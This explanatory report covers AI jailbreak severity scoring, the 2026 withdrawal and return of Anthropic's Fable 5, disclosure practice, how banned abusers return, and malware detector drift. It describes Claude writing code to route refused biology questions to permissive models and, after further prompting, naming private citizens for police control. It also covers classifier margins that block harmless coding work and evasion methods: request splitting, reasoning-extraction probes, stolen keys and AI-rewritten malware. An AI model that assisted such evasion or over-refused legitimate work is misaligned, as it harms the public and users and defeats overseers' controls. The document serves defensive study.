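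Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that defenders need models that will answer them.

Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness." The source said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

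Anthropic later gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of these models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have got by using the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but the comparison covers only the tasks in the report. The exploit code also complicates the company's description of the finding as routine defensive work, because exploit development is one of the uses Anthropic lists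 for its classifiers to block.

The order is unreliable evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, since officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes of the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

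### The return and the safety margin

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

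The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. This happens because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks in case some of them are harmful. Fable 5 already had a much wider margin than earlier models when it launched.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks everything above 50. An attacker rewords a request that scores 70 so that it scores 45, and it gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 20, the classifier blocks the reworded request, but it also blocks a question that scores 30 from a programmer whose software keeps crashing. The extra margin gives the developer some protection against attackers who get better at disguising requests, but an attacker who can take 55 points off the original request still gets through.

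Anthropic argues that the margin also makes many jailbreaks harmless, because they only unlock answers that would have been safe to give. It says this is true of all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June. But the margin hinders people who defend software, among others. A blocked user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which is better than a refusal, but Opus 4.8 could miss a flaw that Fable 5 would have found.

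Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. The programme pays no rewards, unlike the bounties Anthropic ran before the release.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

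| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do as much | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work a person who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
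| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor may raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

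Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the jailbreak would have had a higher rating than it would today. If someone jailbreaks a model to do the same thing now, the rating is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

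On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also start at CJS-0, though an assessor who thought it might work on harder targets could raise the level. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, but the reasoning is sound if the aim is to measure uplift.

But uplift can fall without the world becoming safer. In the AI Security Institute's invented example, attackers kill an expected 20 people a year without the assistant and 40 with it, so the uplift is 20. If a rival's product raises the expected toll without the assistant from 20 to 40, the assistant's uplift drops to zero, but the expected toll with it is still 40. Several companies could release models with the same weakness, and each could cite the others' models to rate its own jailbreaks CJS-0.

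Ratings can also rise. A secret technique scores zero for discoverability until somebody posts it online, and the capability gain may increase if an old technique works on a stronger model. A safety case that cites a CJS rating therefore needs to include the date of the assessment and a plan for reassessment.

### The demand for guardrails nobody can bypass

Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted Anthropic to build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. If such guardrails were possible, a safety case would not need a forecast of how many attackers there will be or how skilled they will become. But many AI security experts told the reporters that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak and that nobody knows a technical fix. Anthropic had said much the same when it withdrew the model.

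CNAS's explanation is that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model gets every possible request right, and attackers search for the mistakes. The government evidently accepted imperfect protection. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and even the new classifier does not stop every use of Amazon's technique.

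CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A developer could use the findings to decide when its old test results no longer apply. The meetings would be better at tracking how much an attacker can achieve in an hour, which testers can measure, than how many people are attacking, which is much harder to see.

A monthly meeting would be too slow for an incident like the one in June, when Fable 5 was withdrawn four days after its release. CNAS wants a permanent government process that reproduces a reported jailbreak, tries it on other companies' models and rates its severity. With such a process, officials could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models themselves before deciding on an order. CNAS's own four axes include "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that works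 through a long task. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 became deeper during two days of testing, and Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

A developer can repair a jailbreak quickly only if someone reports it and the developer acts on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this process often fails. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

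Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy can keep criminals from using a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. The companies also grade the reports themselves and have a reason to play down serious ones.

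The Fable 5 programme on HackerOne has looser rules. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing such an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish the jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure and want biological jailbreaks handled as openly. They also propose an independent body that would grade reports, alert every affected company and let researchers publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

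A researcher who gets no reply may publish or sell the jailbreak, which would add to attack pressure. A developer that discourages reports will also receive fewer of them, and could easily mistake this for a fall in the number of jailbreaks.

The complaints continued into December. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), on a Greek technology site, reports a researcher's claim that Anthropic was not answering emails about jailbreaks that still worked. The researcher had described them in July with collaborators from the Software Engineering Institute. This is one person's account, and the jailbreaks would matter little if they worked only for harmless requests. If any of them are serious, though, Anthropic has taken about five months to make a repair that Clymer and colleagues assume takes one month.

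### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

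In June, Anthropic released a model while AISI was still making progress against its safeguards, and relied on quick repairs. In November, it decided to improve the filters before release. This change does not prove that attackers were winning. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, though this alone does not rule out one of high severity. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates.

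The pause keeps stronger capabilities away from the public while Anthropic works on the filters, but attackers can still improve by practising on the models already on sale. Anthropic will therefore need to test its new filters against the attackers active when it resumes releases, who may be better than those of November.

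## What abusers do after AI companies block or ban them

Hired testers stop when the contract or bounty ends, but someone who wants a model's help with their own project still has that project after a refusal or a ban. If most such people gave up, a safety case could reasonably count on attackers losing interest. AI companies publish some evidence on this in threat reports, which describe the misuse they detect and their response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

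### A virology platform that came back within days

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes in unusual detail what one group did after it was banned. In May 2026, a biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties) on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. They were interested in how well the virus spreads and evades immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

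Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers knew Claude's refusals bothered these customers, so they built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and the other AI companies affected.

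The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partner services that keep no record of conversations. The developers also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

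Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines. The classifier blocked every exchange about the original application, but the ban did not last.

The example by Clymer and colleagues accounts for the time a banned user needs to return. This operator needed a few days. A novice working alone might need far longer, but a novice who subscribed to such a platform wouldn't have to get around the ban, because the operator would do it for every customer at once.

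### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies have secretly used Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It says Alibaba ran the largest operation, and that when Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

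At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If a fraudulent account cost $10 (an invented price) and lasted only one day, bans would add just over one cent to the cost of each exchange. A person who lost a $10 account after every useful answer would pay $10 per answer, roughly 850 times as much. The same ban policy can therefore seriously hinder one attacker while adding little to another's costs.

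Another company in the same group sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The company then ran a larger operation using the few methods that had worked.

A single person can run many accounts. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detectors for this person's habits because it expects further attempts.

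Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, and it can require proof of identity. Both measures should make each replacement account harder to get, but Anthropic doesn't report how much harder.

### What people do after a refusal

A user can try again from the same account after a refusal. An Iranian developer of surveillance software used free Claude accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller, harmless-looking pieces. In another case, Claude refused to prepare a weekly report for a Chinese user connected with the security services, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

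Other users carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators' wider programme employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

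The campaign reached almost nobody. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user's own report said social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI probably didn't find everything, but the removals seem to have hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

Shorter accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic show what happened after several other bans:

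| Operation | Company's action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", Russian propaganda | OpenAI banned its accounts in 2024 | It returned, made fewer images and used other companies' video tools |
| "A2Z", a covert influence campaign | OpenAI banned its accounts in 2024 | Anthropic exposed another campaign by the same actor in 2025 |
| "Nine—emdash Line", Chinese propaganda | OpenAI banned its accounts in 2025 | Part of the network kept posting on X |
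| A phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic banned the developer in 2026 | Design work with Claude stopped, but the system kept running on local models |
| A missile-guidance project in Yemen | Anthropic banned its accounts | The team still had an offline simulation toolkit |

The people behind Stop News kept operating after OpenAI and Meta exposed them, but they did not become more effective. By August 2025 their main X account had 172 followers, though one of their videos had reached 63,300 views. Exposure did change how they worked. The French agency VIGINUM noted that their use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply since the two companies exposed them.

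In Mali and Yemen, the bans came after the users had obtained lasting benefits. The surveillance system was designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, and banning its developer did not switch it off. An AI company can stop a project like this only if it responds before the software works.

### Moving to a less protected model

Zhipu, another of the seven Chinese companies, wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on the model. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is direct evidence of displacement. It is also evidence that Fable's safeguards worked.

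Pushing abusers to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and benefited much less than they would have from a stronger model.

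That advantage lasts only as long as the less protected models stay weak. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may shorten that time. Anthropic finds that the trained model can gain dangerous capabilities even when few of those answers concern dangerous subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A company that copies Claude to build a better product may therefore give banned users a more capable model to switch to.

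Anthropic's September report covers nine months of misuse. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found none of this misuse on Fable or its more restricted Mythos models. This is consistent with strong safeguards pushing abusers elsewhere. But Fable was public for only about two of the nine months, so abusers had little time to try it.

The A2Z case is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because the actor may have been using both companies' models all along rather than moving to Claude after OpenAI's ban. OpenAI increasingly sees groups that use several models for different tasks, and such a group can lose access to one company's models without having to look for a replacement.

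### Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen access

Some people sell ways to evade AI companies' restrictions. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used login details that customers had exposed online to take over their accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's own. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members altered the services and resold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content. The results included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

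Microsoft sued in December 2024, before it knew the defendants' names, and a court order let it seize a website connected to the network. After Microsoft seized the site and the court unsealed the case in January 2025, some members blamed one another, and participants in the group's channels posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. In February Microsoft named four developers, who were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). The company said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and abroad.

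The lawsuit hurt the network more than account bans alone could have, because the sellers lost a website and some of their anonymity. It was less clear that the lawsuit would keep them from starting again. Microsoft told the court that one of the four appeared to live in Iran, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. In February, it was also too early to know whether the buyers had found another seller.

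In December 2023 Microsoft seized websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Sign-ups immediately fell by about 60 percent. Microsoft says this is close to the share it had been identifying as abusive, which suggests that most of the fraudulent sign-ups had stopped. But the group tried to set up new infrastructure, so Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

By 2026 the trade in stolen access had widened. Anthropic describes criminal groups whose only aim is to steal access to AI services, brokers who buy it, and resellers who replace each stolen key when it runs out. (A key is a code that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense.) One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Closing Storm-2139's website did not end this trade, although it may have made it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

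The most restricted models were harder to reach. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

The price of stolen access would help show whether evasion is becoming more expensive. If bans and identity checks were making stolen access scarce, sellers should be able to charge more for it. Anthropic mentions discounts but gives no prices. Even good data on prices over time would be ambiguous, because the price of stolen keys could fall if more customers left their keys exposed, while the model's safeguards stayed as strong as before.

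Buyers also risk being cheated. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other resellers. Fraud like this makes evasion cost more than the advertised price, without any effort by the AI company.

### Jailbreaks that people share for free

In the early days of ChatGPT, much of the exchange of jailbreak prompts was public and free. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them into 131 communities of related prompts. It found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded 95 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

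These figures count against the belief that attackers soon lose interest, at least for a committed minority. They are weaker evidence of how long each jailbreak worked, since a prompt can stay on a website after a developer has blocked it. Over the year, sharing also shifted from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, so anyone who watched only the forums could have mistaken the shift for a decline.

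The figures are also too old to describe today's attackers. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its biological safeguards in the six months before February 2026, which suggests freely shared jailbreaks had become much less useful against the best-protected models.

### What silence after a ban can mean

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse." A persistent group makes a better case study than someone who lost an account and never tried again, so banned users probably return less often than published reports suggest.

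Missed returns make bans look more effective than they are. Suppose a company bans 100 groups, 60 give up and 40 come back, and the company recognises half of those that return. It would see 20 returns and no activity it could link to the other 80 groups. If it assumed that all 80 had given up, it would conclude that bans stop 80 percent of groups, when the true figure is 60 percent, and it would overlook 20 groups that were still active.

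Even experienced investigators find it difficult to recognise a returning group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted the same images as accounts in the Nine—emdash Line network, but OpenAI decided this was not enough to establish a connection. The company knows what happened to the campaign against Takaichi largely because the user came back to ChatGPT with the status report.

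A fairer sample would include every ban over some period, including the unremarkable ones. Anthropic has already studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Following the people behind such a sample for a year would give a rough return rate, and comparing records with other companies would identify some of those who had moved to another service. The companies already share such information occasionally. OpenAI told Anthropic about a group that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya that was using Claude.

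## Malware detectors that lose accuracy as malware changes

AI companies have only a few years of records on the people who misuse their models, and they rarely learn what a banned group did next. Malware researchers have dated samples of malicious software going back much further. *LAMDA* (2025), for example, collects about a million Android apps from between 2013 and 2025. With such samples, researchers can stop updating a detector at one date and measure how well it handles later malware. This tests fairly directly whether attackers keep using the same methods.

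### How a learned detector works

A learned detector is trained on a large collection of programs that experts or antivirus products have labelled malicious or harmless. Software turns each program into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, the functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. A learning algorithm learns which combinations of features are typical of malware. The detector uses these patterns to score new programs and blocks any that score above a threshold. For example, if many torch apps in the collection ran up bills by sending text messages, a new torch app that asks for permission to send texts will get a high score.

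The clues a detector learns stay fixed after training, but software keeps changing. If the detector treats sending text messages as a sign of malware, it would catch fewer criminals if they switched from text-message fraud to stealing bank passwords. It would also raise false alarms if the makers of harmless torch apps added a button that texts for help in an emergency. Security researchers call both kinds of change concept drift.

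### How mixed-up dates inflated the scores

By the late 2010s, some published Android malware detectors scored as high as 0.99 out of 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers ran their tests.

The score in question is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

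F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a phone shop checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 60 apps and is right about 48 of them. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.48 and F1 is 0.6.

In the usual test, researchers shuffle all their samples, train the detector on nine tenths of them and test it on the rest, then repeat this until every sample has been tested. Because of the shuffling, a detector can be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of similar programs, so a detector trained on one member can often recognise the others. In real use, the training data contains no members of a new family.

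Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10 percent were malicious, which is close to their estimate for Android apps in general. They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, in four ways.

| How the test handled dates | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
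| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. The third row is misleading because a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, without learning much about malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The malicious and harmless apps in each part of the test must come from the same period. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real life.

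Breaking the third rule can greatly inflate a detector's score. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86 percent of the apps were malicious. A program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.92 on that test. When Pendlebury and colleagues put the dates in the right order but used 90 percent malware in both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. Calling every app malicious would have scored 0.95, so the unrealistic mix of apps hid the detectors' decline.

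To track the decline, the researchers scored each detector separately for each of the 24 months after training. They summarise the N monthly scores f(1), …, f(N) as the area under the curve that joins them:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is 0.7. Over the 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a third detector, based on deep learning, 0.64, although DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three but lost accuracy fastest.

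Most of the errors were missed malware. MaMaDroid's precision averaged 0.77 over the two years, but its recall averaged only 0.20. A security team that checked only its alarms would have found most of them correct and would not have seen the four fifths of malware it missed. A developer who judges a jailbreak classifier by the requests it blocks could likewise overlook the attacks that get through.

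### Newer measurements

Other studies confirm the decline, but its speed varies widely. *Moirae* (2026) trained older Android detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from each of the next five years. One detector's accuracy fell from 92 percent on 2017 apps to 62 percent on 2021 apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested a standard detector on files that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. Its F1 score fell from 0.948 on the oldest quarter of the files to 0.905 on the newest.

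The decline can be hard to see over a few weeks. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, over 64 weeks. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The detector still caught 94.5 percent of the malware when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of harmless files. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because 12 weeks is much shorter than two or five years. But a safety case could pass a time-ordered test and still become out of date within the year.

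Average accuracy can also hide a sudden failure. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) followed five malware families and retrained its detectors periodically. Accuracy stayed around 98 percent for four of the families but dropped to 60 percent mid-year for the fifth. The paper also tested several measures of how much the malware had changed, but none reliably predicted such drops across families. A developer who plans to retest only when a measure of change looks alarming may therefore retest too late.

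### Ordinary change and deliberate evasion

Some of this decline would happen even if nobody were trying to evade detection. *ADAPT* (2025) distinguishes drift caused by updates to harmless apps from drift caused by changes in malware. Malware can also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new version of Android. But malware writers also have a financial motive to avoid detection, which *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes as the driving force behind drift in this field.

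A time-ordered test measures the combined effect of all these changes, so DREBIN's fall from 0.91 to 0.58 can't show how much stronger attackers became between 2014 and 2016.

The EMBER2024 data come closer to separating them. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. These files come from all 64 weeks, so many are no newer than the training data, and newness alone can't explain why they are hard to detect. The researchers also set aside 2,709 files from 75 families that were missing from the training data.

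The detector's average precision across all possible thresholds was 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files that antivirus products had missed. Part of the drop from 0.997 occurred because precision falls when malware is rarer. Malware made up half the files in the ordinary test, about 2 percent in the test with missed files and about 1 percent in the test with new families. The missed files were therefore harder to detect than the new families, since the detector scored lower on them even though malware was more common in that test. Nobody recorded whether the missed files were designed to evade antivirus products, so some may have done so by luck.

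*REPLICANT* (2026) tests the two effects separately. It measures how well detectors recognise new malware over three years and how often an attacking program can disguise malware well enough to get past them. With no updates, the detectors averaged an F1 of 26.7 out of 100. Attackers evaded a detector 99.9 percent of the time when they knew how it worked and 93.9 percent of the time when they didn't.

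Training on disguised malware reduced the informed attackers' success rate to 0.6 percent. Retraining these hardened detectors on newer samples, to keep up with ordinary changes in malware, undid part of that protection and raised the rate to 19.4 percent. Combining both kinds of training kept the rate at 0.6 percent and raised the average F1 to 49.0, which is still low. The experiment shows that detectors need separate tests for ordinary change and for evasion. Because its attackers are programs, it doesn't measure how much of the decline outside the laboratory comes from evasion.

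### What happens after a takedown

Police can also reduce the number of attacks by seizing the computers that criminals use. In January 2021, police in several countries disrupted Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold other criminals access to their victims. Emotet returned that November. LockBit, a group that rented out ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), had a new website within a week of police seizing its servers in February 2024.

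The speed of a group's return is only one measure of a takedown. Police also used LockBit's seized website to publish information about the group, which could scare off customers even after its servers were back online. Many people avoided infection during the ten months Emotet was gone.

The quiet period after a takedown is a poor basis for a forecast. A company that counted Emotet attacks in the summer of 2021 would have found a steep fall, and might have credited its own defences or concluded that the attackers had lost interest. A developer whose safety case relies on a recent drop in attacks should therefore check whether a takedown caused it, and allow for the group's return.

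### Malware written or altered with AI

AI could make detectors lose accuracy faster by helping attackers change their programs more often. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware the group had found that uses a language model while running. One example, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, and one version was meant to do this every hour. If that version worked, a single infected computer would expose detectors to 24 new variants a day.

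PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment. Its rewriting function was switched off in samples Google examined, and the program couldn't break into a device. But a Russian government-backed group used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write the commands for collecting documents.

Security specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. One consultant told Assured Intelligence (2025) that the discoveries were "pretty minor", while an executive at the security firm Forescout saw them as the first evidence of AI operating inside an attack. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security firm ESET at first mistook PromptLock, a prototype built by the university's own researchers, for an active threat.

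By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found AI-written filler code in malware used against Ukrainian organisations (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, apparently to look like a routine administrative tool. Google still described AI-based disguises as "often experimental".

Two security companies have tried to measure the effect across many samples:

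| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files studied | 405 linked to AI in some way | 22,331 with signs of AI use |
| Main finding | 12 had reached customers' computers | Signature-based antivirus missed 39% at first |
| Could existing tools detect them? | Yes, all 12 | Yes, mostly, by their structure or behaviour |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) concludes that most AI malware is research code, test material or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The report's figures cover only malware that someone had already identified, and its customer data end in June 2025, so they are poor evidence about late 2026.

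Arctic Wolf, which also sells security products, found many more files, but its 39 percent figure is hard to interpret. Signature-based antivirus looks for known malicious code, so it often misses new programs whether a person or an AI wrote them, and Arctic Wolf gives no comparable figure for malware written without AI. Some of the files also didn't work, and failing to detect those would do no harm.

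Counts of AI-written malware are unreliable. Arctic Wolf looked for signs such as tutorial-style comments and emoji. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) searched Android malware for AI-written code with two automatic tools, which wrongly flagged some samples from before 2018. Such methods also miss AI-written code if the malware's author has tidied it up.

There is better evidence that AI makes attackers more numerous and faster than that it makes their malware harder to detect. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4 percent of its files to known groups or targeted attacks, and attributes most of the rest to unknown or less skilled people. Unit 42 found seven versions of one ransomware program, all built by its developer within six days. At that rate, a detector retrained once a month would face about 35 new versions before its next update. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one criminal using AI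 agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details.

In November 2026 Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human direction. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the attackers' system studied newly published software patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws the patches fixed, and attacked, working fast but leaving conspicuous traces. Such a system raises attack pressure by greatly increasing what an attacker achieves per hour, even if each attack is easier to notice.

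### What it costs to keep up

Defenders can retrain a detector on newer samples, but an expert or another reliable source has to label them first. They can also have the detector set aside its least confident classifications for a person to check later. Pendlebury and colleagues measured both options over their two test years.

| Response | Apps to label | Apps set aside | DREBIN's average F1 | MaMaDroid's average F1 |
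|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Retrain monthly on the least certain 1% | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Retrain monthly on the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Retrain monthly on everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Set uncertain cases aside | 0 | 10,283 for DREBIN, 3,595 for MaMaDroid | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The first few labels are the most valuable. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, the 1 percent option takes about nine days over two years and the 10 percent option about 90. Labelling everything would take 900 days, which is longer than the two years, and would add little to DREBIN's score. Even with every sample labelled, DREBIN doesn't reach the 0.91 it scored when the dates were mixed.

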